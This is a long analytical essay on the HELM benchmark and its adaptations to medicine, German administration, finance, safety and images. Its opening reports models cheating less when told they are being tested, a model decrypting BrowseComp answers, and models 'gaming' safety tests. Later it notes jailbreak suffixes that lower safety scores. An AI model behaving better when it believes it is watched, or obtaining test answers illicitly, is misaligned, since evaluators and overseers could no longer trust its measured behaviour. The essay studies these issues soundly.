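A small experiment with Anthropic's models found a gap in the other direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. In one version, peralice began the prompt by telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

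| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheats less than Fable 5.1 in both columns, but the gap grows from 23 to 46 points when the models are told about the test. The author calls the result tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task. The result does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hints at what the test measures.

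Tests of ability have the same problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model can find such information.

Models recognise tests at different rates, and these rates change quickly. Differences in recognition, or in how models react to it, could make a ranking unreliable. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones within a few months. A safety ranking that includes both older and newer models may therefore compare some that recognised the test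 with others that did not.

Developers have begun to disclose how often their models recognise tests, but readers also need to know how this affects the results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the report gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour.

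Even counting these cases may become harder. One way to detect that a model recognises a test is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening. A model that mentions tests less often may simply be writing down less of what influences its behaviour.

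Evaluators can estimate the effect by running each item with and without a mention of the test and reporting the difference, as HELM does for typos. A difference of zero would not rule out an effect, because the model may have recognised the test in both versions. Comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is a better check, and OpenAI has started to track that gap. This comparison requires records of how customers use a model, which outside evaluators generally don't have.

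## How was the approach adapted to medicine?

MedHELM adds the medical coverage missing from HELM's 2022 benchmark and is the most developed version of HELM for a single field. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft released it as a preprint in 2025, with 35 benchmarks. The revised version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026 with 37 benchmarks. A MedHELM benchmark is roughly one HELM scenario together with its prompt and metric.

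Models already scored about 99% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, but an exam tests little of hospital staff's daily work. Bedi and colleagues cite a review of earlier medical evaluations that found only 5% used real patient records and around 64% dealt only with exams and diagnosis. A HELM medical leaderboard from June 2024, whose files are still on Stanford NLP's server, also relied largely on exam-style questions, including MedQA, the Indian exam questions of MedMCQA and MMLU subjects such as anatomy.

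### What the clinicians validated

MedHELM's taxonomy has three levels. For example, the task "generate differential diagnoses" belongs to the subcategory "supporting diagnostic decisions", within the category "clinical decision support". The team took its tasks from the same review of earlier evaluations and worked with a clinician to sort them into a draft of 98 tasks, 21 subcategories and five categories. Like HELM's use of conference tracks, starting from this review favours what researchers had already studied.

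The team then surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 specialties at four institutions. The clinicians first assigned each subcategory to one of the five categories, and 96.7% of their answers matched the team's. Guessing would have produced 20%, so the categories are clear, though some of the names make the answer obvious. For example, "managing research enrollment" could hardly belong anywhere except "medical research assistance". The match rate also doesn't measure whether the taxonomy contains the right tasks.

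In the second part, the clinicians rated how comprehensive the draft was, from 1 (it covered very few routine medical tasks) to 5 (it covered all of them). The average rating was 4.21. They also wrote 107 comments, which the team used to expand the taxonomy to 22 subcategories and 121 tasks. The rating is evidence that clinicians saw no major gap, but it is an overall impression and doesn't show which missing tasks matter most.

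Both numbers describe the draft, so they don't cover tasks the team added afterwards. According to the taxonomy, administrators, office staff and billing specialists do the administrative work, but the team surveyed only clinicians. People who schedule staff or argue with insurers might have rated the administrative tasks differently.

### What "complete coverage" means

The 2025 suite combined 17 existing benchmarks, 13 new ones and five that the team reformulated from medical data nobody had yet used to test models. Of these 35, 14 were public, seven gated (users need approval) and 14 private. The journal version added two existing public tests of clinical decision support. Most of the new benchmarks use patient records from Stanford's hospitals, but one contains mental health counselling from India and another care plans from Nigeria.

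Each of the 22 subcategories has at least one benchmark, which the team calls full coverage, but 15 have only one. Coverage of the 121 tasks is much thinner. Even if each of the 37 benchmarks tested two tasks and none overlapped, 47 tasks would be untested. The taxonomy also includes finding abnormalities in medical images, which text benchmarks can't test.

Some benchmarks are also a poor match for the subcategory they represent. Each of these three is the only one in its row:

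| Subcategory | Tasks it contains | What the benchmark asks |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling resources and staff | Staff schedules, inventory, equipment | Is this patient eligible for hospice care? |
| Recording research processes | Study protocols, grant applications, manuscripts | Did this patient receive a further transplant? |
| Overseeing financial activities | Billing codes, insurers, operating costs | Which billing codes fit this discharge summary? |

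The billing benchmark tests one of the tasks in its subcategory, and the other two test none of theirs. A hospital that wants help with staff schedules learns nothing from a model's score on recognising that a patient qualifies for a hospice. "Complete coverage" therefore means that every subcategory has at least one benchmark. HELM's first principle requires more than this, because readers should be able to see the gaps, and here a subcategory can have a benchmark while some of its tasks go untested. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that using a single benchmark per subcategory limits the conclusions they can draw.

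Coverage is even narrower for outsiders. Four of the five administration benchmarks are private, and the fifth is gated. Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM* documentation says that only authorised members of an organisation can reproduce results on that organisation's private data. Other developers can submit a model for the Stanford team to test, but they can't check the items or the answers.

### The same prompt for every model

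MedHELM follows HELM's principle of standardisation closely. Each benchmark uses one prompt template for all models, sets the temperature to zero, and has no more than about 1,000 items. Most of the 24 benchmarks with closed answers count exact matches. The billing benchmark uses an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's codes that are correct with the share of the correct codes that the model found. For EHRSQL, where the model turns a question into a database query, the evaluator runs the query and checks the result.

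Giving every model the same prompt has limits, as one prompt printed in the journal article shows. The model has to decide whether a patient's message leaks confidential information. The first instruction is to give "a simple A or B response", but a later one is to return "privacy-leaking" or "non-privacy-leaking". The correct answer is a letter and the metric is exact match, so under a strict reading, a model that classified the message correctly but followed the last instruction would get no credit. All nine models received the same text, but part of each score may depend on which instruction the model followed. Prompts can matter a great deal in this suite, as the DSPy study showed for medical calculations.

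### Five missing qualities

MedHELM departs furthest from HELM on the second principle. Of HELM's seven categories of metric, it keeps accuracy and a form of efficiency. It does not measure calibration, robustness, fairness, bias or toxicity across the whole suite. The journal article's section on "robustness testing" concerns the scoring method. The team did not add typos or change the dialect of the test items to see whether the models still performed as well.

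Some of these qualities are instead tested in separate benchmarks. In RaceBias, a model judges whether a medical answer contains harmful or inaccurate race-based content. In MedHallu, it judges whether an answer contains invented facts, and in Medec, it tries to find errors in a medical text. All three measure how well a model judges someone else's writing, so a model could do well on them and still write biased advice. HELM's designers introduced multi-metric measurement to avoid relying on separate tests like these.

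Leaving out toxicity is easy to defend, since HELM found almost none in ordinary question answering. Robustness and calibration are harder to leave out in medicine, because clinical notes are full of abbreviations and inconsistencies, and doctors need to know when to distrust an answer. Bedi and colleagues call calibration crucial for clinical use and list its absence as a limitation.

They report efficiency as the estimated cost in dollars of evaluating each model, assuming that it always writes the maximum permitted number of tokens. These totals include the cost of grading, which makes cheap models look more expensive than they are:

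| Model | Answering | Grading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $39 | $766 | $805 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $780 | $792 | $1,572 |
| o3-mini | $802 | $960 | $1,761 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $892 | $958 | $1,850 |

o3-mini costs about twice as much as GPT-4o mini in total, but about 20 times as much for answering alone, which is mainly what a hospital pays for when it deploys a model. The preprint's summary stated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40% less than the top models, but the preprint's table implied 13% at most. The journal version gives 15%, which matches its updated comparison with DeepSeek R1.

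### How the jury grades free text

Thirteen benchmarks require free-text answers, such as a clinical note based on a doctor-patient conversation. Word overlap with a reference answer is a poor measure because an answer with the wrong dose may differ from it by only one word. MedHELM instead uses an *LLM jury* of three language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model rates every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the answer's score is the mean of the nine ratings.

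With a simple mean, high ratings for completeness and clarity can offset a low rating for accuracy. If all three jurors give an answer 1 for accuracy and 5 for both completeness and clarity, it scores 3.67. An answer with 4 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 4 for clarity gets the same score. Clarity also barely distinguishes the models, because the jurors' average ratings for it ranged from 4.74 to 4.97. A safer rule would cap the total score of any answer with a low accuracy rating.

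### Does the jury agree with clinicians?

To test the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers on the same three criteria, with at least two clinicians for each answer. Thirty-one answers came from ACI-Bench, which tests note writing, and 25 from MEDIQA, which contains patients' questions. The team first rescaled each rater's scores to remove differences in strictness. It then calculated an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of agreement:

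ICC = (MS_cases − MS_error) / MS_cases

MS_cases reflects how much the ratings vary from one answer to another, and MS_error reflects how much the raters disagree about the same answer. The ICC is 1 when they agree perfectly. Because the rescaling removes differences in strictness, the ICC shows whether the jury and the clinicians prefer the same answers, but not whether the jury is too generous overall.

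The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings.

| Agreement | All 56 answers | ACI-Bench | MEDIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury with clinicians | 0.47 (0.10–0.69) | 0.31 (0–0.67) | 0.63 (0.15–0.83) |
| ROUGE-L with clinicians | 0.36 (0–0.63) | 0.45 (0–0.73) | 0.34 (0–0.71) |
| BERTScore with clinicians | 0.44 (0.05–0.67) | 0.25 (0–0.64) | 0.67 (0.25–0.85) |
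| Between clinicians | 0.43 (0.30–0.59) | 0.46 (0.20–0.95) | 0.52 (0.50–0.53) |

The evidence in the first column is too weak to support the preprint's conclusion that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians. The intervals for 0.47 and 0.43 overlap almost completely, and on ACI-Bench the jury agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with each other. The jury also wasn't the best automatic measure on either benchmark alone, since ROUGE-L did better on ACI-Bench and BERTScore did slightly better on MEDIQA.

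The comparison with clinicians is also uneven. The 0.47 measures agreement between the average of three jurors and the average of at least two clinicians, whereas the 0.43 measures agreement between pairs of individual clinicians. Averages contain less noise than single ratings, so they tend to agree more closely even if no juror is better than a clinician. A fairer test would compare one clinician with the average of the others, then compare the jury with that average. The agreement is modest in any case. If both sets of ratings are equally spread out, an ICC of 0.47 under this formula corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.31.

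The sample is small compared with the roughly 6,600 items per model that the jury scores across the 13 free-text benchmarks. On 11 of these benchmarks, the jury was not compared with clinicians. One of the 11 asks for an empathetic reply to a mental health patient, and the jury's agreement with clinicians on clinical notes is unlikely to carry over to that task.

All three jurors were also among the nine models in the ranking, so they graded their own answers. Language models might favour text that resembles their own. Any such preference can't explain why DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini led on free text, because neither was a juror. Llama 3.3 was a juror and still came second to last in note generation. But self-preference could have changed the order of closely matched models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

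The journal version reports that the rankings hardly depend on which models are on the jury. It describes testing "all seven possible three-judge combinations", but three jurors can form only one jury of three, and seven is the number of possible juries with one, two or three members. The rankings from these juries had an average correlation of at least 0.83 on 12 benchmarks and 0.54 on the other, NoteExtract. Some of this agreement is automatic because the juries share members, and jurors that miss the same errors would also agree. The team could test self-preference directly by removing each juror's ratings of its own answers and ranking the models again.

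For now, the jury is a reasonable way to compare models roughly. A hospital that wants to know whether a model's notes are good enough to use still needs its own clinicians to read some of them.

### Results by category

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the range of their average scores in the journal version.

| Category | Benchmarks | Graded by jury | Lowest to highest score |
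|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 8 | 5 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 2 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0 | 0.53–0.63 |

Bedi and colleagues suggest that models do well at notes and patient communication because they are good at writing, and worse at administration perhaps because their training lacked administrative data. The scoring method may also explain the gap. As the third column shows, the two categories with the highest scores rely most on the jury, and the jurors rated nearly everything highly. A jury score of 0.8 and an exact-match score of 0.8 don't measure the same thing, so the table is weak evidence that models write notes better than they handle paperwork. Comparing models within one category is safer.

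Scores also varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. In administration, the models scored 0.78 to 0.91 on deciding whether to refer patients to a particular clinic, but only 0.19 to 0.35 on billing codes. Medical calculations (0.11 to 0.35) and database queries (0.07 to 0.32) were similarly hard. These low scores are more useful to a hospital than the category averages because they show which jobs the models of 2025 could not do reliably.

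One benchmark can strongly influence a category's results. EHRSHOT, which asks a model to predict from a patient's record whether an event will occur, accounts for about half of o3-mini's lead over DeepSeek R1 in clinical decision support. R1 scored 0.22 on it, while the cheap GPT-4o mini scored 0.91. The small Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.81, though it did far worse than the leading models on exam questions. If most of the events never happen, a model could get such a high score by nearly always predicting "no", and exact match would not reveal this.

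The journal version also argues that general leaderboards can't predict medical performance. It reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash fell 42 percentile points, from the 86th percentile on the general leaderboard LM Arena to the 44th on MedHELM. Part of that drop arose because LM Arena ranked 224 models of all kinds, while MedHELM ranked nine strong ones. Gemini was fourth on LM Arena among the six models compared, and fourth out of nine is the 67th percentile, so it would have lost at least 19 points even if the order had stayed the same. The order did change, with Gemini falling from fourth to sixth among these models and o3-mini rising from fifth to second. These changes are a reason to run medical tests, but a weaker one than the percentiles suggest.

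### Newer models

OpenAI's GPT-5 led the MedHELM leaderboard on 5 February 2026 with a mean win rate of 0.703, ahead of o4-mini at 0.697, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026). Win rates depend on which models are compared, so these figures don't show how far GPT-5 has improved on DeepSeek R1's 0.66, or whether it is any better at billing codes.

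Some of the benchmarks have become saturated sooner than others. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA*, part of a database with results for 13 models from MedHELM's release 4.0.0, marks the US exam questions as saturated. The database does not mark the queries in *MedHELM EHRSQL* or the harder exam cases in *MedHELM Medbullets* as saturated.

Evidence from outside MedHELM also suggests rapid progress, mostly in medical knowledge and diagnosis. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a Microsoft system built around OpenAI's o3 that scored 85.5% on difficult published cases, compared with 20% for physicians. The physicians worked without their usual tools, so the gap overstates the system's practical advantage. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised clinical assistants on three medical benchmarks in a June 2026 study, summarised in Darwin Research's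 *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026). Neither result shows whether models have improved at the administrative work where MedHELM's scores were lowest.

MedHELM has continued as a separate project since CRFM stopped adding results to HELM's leaderboards. MedHELM's package page describes it as independently developed, and version 0.8.0 came out in September 2026. The standard installation includes four benchmarks, on research abstracts, medical calculations, medication questions and invented facts. None covers note generation or administration. The developers want to make it easier for hospitals to add private data. Hospitals can already build their own benchmarks from a prompt template, a spreadsheet of items and a short configuration file.

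## How was it adapted to government, finance, safety and other media?

MedHELM kept HELM's uniform test conditions but dropped most of its extra metrics. Developers in other fields made different choices, which can be compared by what each team held constant, what it measured besides accuracy and what it said was missing.

### German public administration

About 5.4 million people worked in Germany's public sector in 2024, and more than a million of them are likely to retire by 2030. Many authorities hope language models can take over some of the work. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, observe that these authorities often choose a model because it is in the news or because it is German. The team works at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, and named its benchmark after the German for "evaluating models for public administration".

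The team used ten German datasets, six of which it built itself, because a translated American benchmark would still contain questions about US civics, which are irrelevant to German officials. After feedback sessions with ministries and more than 20 public-sector events, the team settled on three tasks, which were summarising documents, answering questions about a given text and listing a document's main topics.

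Each dataset has one prompt for all 39 models. If a document is too long for a model, the software cuts off the end. But each model ran with its own default decoding settings, and many open models were compressed to four bits per parameter while others were not. MÖVE is therefore less standardised than HELM, and a low score may partly reflect the compression. The team says it has not yet studied this effect.

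The table shows the leading models. The last column counts the models whose 95% confidence intervals overlap with the leader's, including the leader.

| Task | Leader | Score | Models in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Mistral Large 3 | 0.780 | 1 |
| Question answering | Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.704 | 16 |
| Topic extraction | Gemma2 9B | 0.671 | 7 |
| Average of the three | GPT-4o Mini | 0.699 | 10 |

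Only summarisation has a clear winner. Gemma2 9B, a small model, led topic extraction partly because it kept its lists short. The weakest models wrote 20 to 60 times as much as the task required, so the score depends on following the format as well as understanding the document.

GPT-4o Mini, which has the highest average, is also the judge that grades factual correctness. Dalerci and colleagues compared it with two other judges and found no significant evidence that any of them favoured its own answers. However, each comparison included only 40 answers from each judge's own model, so it could have missed a small preference. Small differences matter because ten models share the top group. The judges also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.42 to 0.68, and only one of five metrics passed the usual threshold of 0.67. The team advises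 reading its rankings as broad tiers.

Each dataset within a task has equal weight, so 40 documents with expert-written summaries count as much as 1,530 publications from a ministry's website. Weighting datasets by size would shrink the top group in question answering from 16 models to four. It would also make the ranking depend mostly on existing public datasets, which are less relevant to officials. Adding the team's own datasets moved 16 of the 39 models by at least five places in the question-answering ranking, though some of that movement may be noise from small samples.

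### Criteria beyond a model's answers

HELM's metrics rely mostly on a model's inputs and outputs. Because a public authority also has to justify its choice of supplier, MÖVE adds four governance criteria: hallucination, sustainability, transparency, and politics and values.

To score transparency, two people read each developer's public documents and answered 21 questions drawn mainly from the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Each answer earned up to two points. Scores ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42, and the Swiss model Apertus 70B scored highest. Almost 85% of the models came with no information about the energy used in training.

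Models from companies that had signed the code averaged 27.6 points, against 26.3 for the rest. Dalerci and colleagues call this difference marginal and attribute it mainly to better documentation of how customers may use the models. But signing the code itself earns two points on one of the 21 questions. Without that question, the signatories would average 25.6, less than the rest. The data therefore provide no evidence that signatories document their models better overall.

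For sustainability, the team estimated the energy per query from a model's size and the length of its output, then converted it into a score:

Sustainability = 1 / (1 + log₁₀(1 + E))

E is the energy in watt-hours. Teuken 7B used the least (0.647) and scored 0.82, while DeepSeek R1 used the most (40.6) and scored 0.38. The logarithm reduces a 63-fold difference in energy to about a twofold difference in score, so the watt-hours are more useful for comparing running costs. In summarisation, for instance, Mistral Large 3 beat GPT-4o Mini by only 0.010 but used an estimated 27 times as much energy. That ratio is uncertain because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o Mini's size.

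The estimate also leaves out the energy used to process a model's input. When the team measured consumption directly in 31 runs, the typical result was close to the estimate, but for topic extraction from long documents the measured figure was up to nine times higher.

The hallucination score is the share of claims in an answer that the supplied text supports. It has its own heading, but it already counts towards the question-answering score, so it adds less information than a separate measure would.

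The test of values is the hardest to interpret. Models had to argue about eight values from the German constitution, such as human dignity and freedom, as if on a political talk show. Two automatic classifiers rated each text as supporting, neutral toward or opposing the value. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.964 with one classifier and 0.588 with the other. A balanced discussion also scores lower than unqualified praise, although an official might prefer the balanced text. European models scored highest on most values, a finding the team calls preliminary, but these scoring problems make it weak evidence that the models share those values.

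Dalerci and colleagues plan to add security, fairness between social groups, translation, longer conversations and agents. Their security criterion would include robustness to rephrased inputs. They do not list calibration or toxicity, even though they switched off safety filters where they could.

### Finance without new test runs

Before a bank can test a new model on its own data, it has to check the supplier's security and agree on how the supplier will handle that data. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) avoids this work by using published scores instead of running any models. Hudson, of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, turned the scores of 288 models on 452 benchmarks into ratings for areas of banking.

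The method has two layers of categories, both from existing standards. Hudson assigns each benchmark to one or more of 41 work activities, such as "processing information", from a US government catalogue. Each activity then contributes to some of 38 banking domains, such as payments or regulatory compliance.

Benchmarks do not count equally. Each has a weight:

Weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

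Discrimination measures how far apart the ten best recent models score. Coverage is the share of models from the past 12 months that have a result, and recency measures how new those models are. Each factor runs from 0 to 1. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 has a weight of 0.054, because few models have a result on it and most of those are old. A saturated benchmark loses influence automatically, because the best models no longer differ on it.

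The models then play a tournament under the Elo system, which chess players also use. Whenever two models have scores on the same benchmark, the higher score wins, and each model's rating changes by:

Change = 32 × weight × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Between equally rated models, the expected result is 0.5. A win then adds 16 points on a benchmark with a weight of 1, and less than one point on the benchmark in the example. After 20 rounds, Hudson rescales the ratings for each activity to an average of 50. A domain's rating is the average of its activities' ratings.

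This approach gives up standardisation almost entirely. Developers, outside testers and online communities produced the scores with their own prompts and settings, and Hudson did not verify the scores. If one developer used an elaborate prompt and another a plain one, the higher score still counts as an ordinary win in the tournament. A lead of 0.1 points also counts as much as a lead of 20 points.

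Hudson tried four ways of weighting the benchmarks and found that the resulting rankings had correlations above 0.90. This suggests that the exact weighting formula matters little. It does not show that the underlying scores are comparable, because all four versions used the same scores.

Hudson is more open about gaps in coverage. Public benchmarks test only 24 of the 41 work activities, and the other 17, such as negotiating and staffing, are visibly left empty. The links between the layers cause problems that are harder to see. Trade banking and wholesale trading both depend only on "analyzing data or information", so each model gets the same rating for both. "Product specific fulfillment" depends only on "assisting and caring for others", whose 21 benchmarks include a test of medical conversations. Few models have results on specialised compliance tests, so the formula gives those tests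 little weight, although a bank may need them most.

A bank can use the ratings to draw up a shortlist, as Hudson recommends, but the final choice requires testing the candidates under the same conditions. HELM Finance, a 2024 Stanford leaderboard that Hudson mentions, applies HELM to financial tasks, including FinQA (calculations from financial reports), FinanceBench (questions about company filings) and BANKING77 (sorting customers' messages by topic). Such tests cover only a small part of a bank's work, but they allow a fairer comparison on that part.

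### Safety

By 2024, safety researchers had many benchmarks but few results that compared models on the same ones. A survey counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, but evaluators of leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues responded by running 24 models on the same five benchmarks. They covered six risk categories from a taxonomy of AI companies' usage policies: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

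Three of the benchmarks (SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and AnthropicRedTeam) contain harmful requests or attempts to provoke harmful answers. A model that refused everything would do well on all three. XSTest would lower that model's score because it also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. BBQ, which HELM used in 2022, tests for social prejudice. The overall score is the mean of the five results, so needless refusals affect it much less than harmful answers do.

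GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B graded the answers on every benchmark except BBQ. Both were also among the 24 models evaluated, as the jurors were in MedHELM. Another difficulty with grading safety is that a cautious model may refuse to grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest safety score, but when the team tried it as a judge of answers from Databricks' DBRX, it graded only 72.8% of them, while GPT-4o graded them all. Such refusals can distort a ranking because the most harmful answers are the most likely to go ungraded, and leaving them out would make the worst models look safer.

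The team also tested nine models on HarmBench requests with an added string of characters designed to defeat safety training. Scores fell by an average of 25.9%, and the models' ranking changed. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from 0.913 to 0.625, while GPT-4o mini fell only from 0.849 to 0.765. Llama 3 8B rose from sixth place to third. As in HELM's tests with typos, results on ordinary inputs did not show which models would handle altered ones best.

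Kaiyom and colleagues state that their benchmark cannot be used to certify any model as safe, and that even the highest-scoring models are very likely to behave unsafely in some cases. This warning is important, but it would be more informative if they listed the risks in the taxonomy that the five benchmarks leave out.

### When metrics share a name

A metric means the same thing for every model on a common leaderboard, but often not across the wider literature. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and recorded how each defines its metrics. NESSiE's "safe score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, CASTLE's "safety score" measures safety for a particular user, and MedSafetyBench's measures medical safety. A high refusal rate is good when the requests are harmful but bad in OR-Bench, which counts refusals of safe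 requests.

Benchmarks also define "attack success rate" differently. Some count every successful attack, while others count similar attacks once or grade the severity of the harm. A reader comparing two published rates could conclude that one model was safer when only the scoring method differed.

Definitions can also change what a benchmark measures. NESSiE pairs a request that the model should refuse with one that it should answer. If a model handles 80% of each kind correctly, it could handle both requests correctly in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs, depending on how often its mistakes fall in the same pairs. Two separate scores would not show this percentage, so NESSiE also reports a joint score.

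Solanke shows that these conflicts recur but does not count how often, so the examples don't show how many published comparisons are wrong. Solanke recommends that every new benchmark state what each metric means, who or what does the judging, and how the scores are combined.

### Images and audio

HELM's own successors also changed what their metrics mean. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) introduced HEIM, which tests models that create images from written descriptions. *VHELM* (2024) covers vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text.

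HEIM measures 12 qualities. It keeps five of HELM's: robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It replaces accuracy with *alignment* (whether the image matches the description) and quality (whether it looks like a real photograph), because there is no single correct image of a dog on a beach. It also drops calibration and adds aesthetics, originality, reasoning, knowledge and the ability to handle several languages.

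VHELM has nine qualities. Its models answer questions, so accuracy returns as the main metric, and the team added visual perception and safety. It left out both calibration and efficiency. Three qualities appear under the same name in all the versions but measure different things:

| Quality | HELM | HEIM | VHELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Which groups a text mentions | Gender and skin tone of people in the images | Whether a model guesses a person's job from a photo |
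| Toxicity | Share of toxic texts | Share of inappropriate images | Mainly whether a model recognises hateful memes |
| Robustness | Worst score after typos and similar changes | Change in score after typos | Accuracy with typos, unusual images and misleading questions |

The difference in toxicity matters most, because a model could be excellent at recognising hateful memes and still write abusive text. A good VHELM toxicity score would therefore not be evidence of low toxicity in HELM's sense.

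The score matrix also changed form, because HEIM and VHELM assign most qualities to particular datasets, which HELM did not do. VHELM scores each of its 22 models on all nine qualities but does not measure all nine on each dataset. A model's bias score may come from photos of people at work and its reasoning score from charts. For fairness, robustness and languages, HEIM is closer to HELM's design, because it alters the same set of image captions to test all three.

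Some of HEIM's metrics did not apply to every model. One toxicity measure counts how often Stable Diffusion's safety filter blacks out an image, and another counts how often DALL-E 2 rejects a prompt, so neither is available for other models. The team could still compare all 26 models with general detectors of nudity and other unsuitable content.

Lee and colleagues paid people to rate images, with at least five raters per image and at least 100 images for each quality rated. Automatic metrics agreed with these ratings only moderately, with correlations of 0.42 for alignment, 0.59 for photographic quality and 0.39 for aesthetics. An evaluation without human raters would have cost less but reflected what users see less accurately. Raters gave real photographs an average of 4.48 out of 5 for realism, and no model scored above 3.

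HEIM also found trade-offs. DALL-E 2 beat 97% of its rivals on alignment but only 10% on gender bias, while minDALL-E came first on gender bias but beat only 15% on alignment. The bias measure depends on software that detects the gender of people in an image. If a weak model draws people unclearly, detector errors may account for some of its apparent balance.

The VHELM team avoided human raters to keep testing fast and cheap. It turned many questions into multiple choice and used another vision-language model to grade some of the free-text answers. Open models did much worse than closed ones, and the team suspects that the open models could not follow even simple instructions. If so, part of the gap comes from the required answer format rather than from differences in visual ability.

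A later version, AHELM, extends the approach to models that take audio and text. Testing them requires audio equivalents of HELM's altered inputs, because background noise and accents matter more in audio than spelling does.

### What transfers and what has to be rebuilt

Software and test routines transfer most easily. HEIM and VHELM both run on HELM's code, and VHELM also keeps the limit of 1,000 items per scenario and the mean win rate. Programs that add typos to exam questions can also add them to image captions. For the Arabic leaderboard, Mai and colleagues combined the existing software with established Arabic tests and a new prompt template. Writing one fixed prompt per dataset takes little work in any field.

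Metrics need more care, because each new field requires checking the scoring method against human judgement, as Lee and colleagues did for images. When Dalerci and colleagues asked for German summaries, some models replied in other languages, which barely affected their scores on the standard measures of meaning. The team had to add a metric for the share of summaries written in German, which was 45.8% for EuroLLM 1.7B, a model designed for European languages.

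A taxonomy can come from an existing standard, as Hudson's did, but people who know the work still have to check whether each test belongs under its heading. MedHELM's scheduling benchmark contains questions about hospice care, a mismatch like Hudson's link between banking and caring for others.

Reference answers are often the most expensive part of an adaptation. MÖVE's experts summarized only 40 documents, using the bullet-point format officials had requested. The ministry's website supplied 1,530 more summaries at little cost, but the team could check only a sample. The website's summaries are also extremely short, averaging 91 words for documents of about 23,000 words. Summaries written by website editors may therefore not show what officials need.

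The table compares the adaptations, with MedHELM included for reference.

| Adaptation | Held constant | Measured besides accuracy | Declared missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedHELM | Prompts, temperature, scoring | Cost | Calibration; more than one benchmark for most subcategories |
| MÖVE | Prompts, rules for long documents, scoring | Energy, transparency, hallucination, political values | Security, fairness, translation, conversations, agents |
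| Hudson's meta-benchmark | Only the method of combining scores | No separate qualities | Verified scores, 17 work activities, cost, local regulations |
| HELM Safety | Test sets, judges, scoring | Harmful answers, needless refusals, social bias | Many risks, and depth within each risk |
| HEIM | Descriptions, scoring, human rating questions | Eleven qualities besides alignment, including aesthetics, originality and bias | Two toxicity measures for most models |
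| VHELM | Prompts, settings, scoring | Bias, fairness, robustness, toxicity, safety, languages | Models that produce images; nuances that automatic scoring misses |

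## How did HELM itself change between 2022 and 2026?

When Stanford's team updated its leaderboards, it kept the parts of HELM that suited it, much as teams in other fields did. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues had promised a map of language models "continually updated over time". The table compares the original benchmark with five later leaderboards, based on Stanford's launch posts.

| Leaderboard | Scenarios | Models | Solved examples in the prompt | Qualities besides accuracy | Scores combined by | Declared missing |
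|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Classic, November 2022 | 16 core, 26 targeted | 30 | Five | Six | Mean win rate | Other languages, copywriting, interaction with people, and more |
| HELM Lite, December 2023 | 10 | 31 | Five | None | Mean win rate | Safety, instruction following, dialogue, other media |
| HELM Instruct, February 2024 | 7 | 4 | None | Five rated criteria in place of accuracy | Mean for each criterion | No list |
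| HELM Capabilities, March 2025 | 5 | 22 | None | None | Mean score | No list |
| HELM Long Context, September 2025 | 5 | 11 | None on four tasks | None | Mean score | Images, realistic conversations, use of tools |
| HELM Arabic, December 2025 | 7 | No total given | None | None | Mean score | No list |

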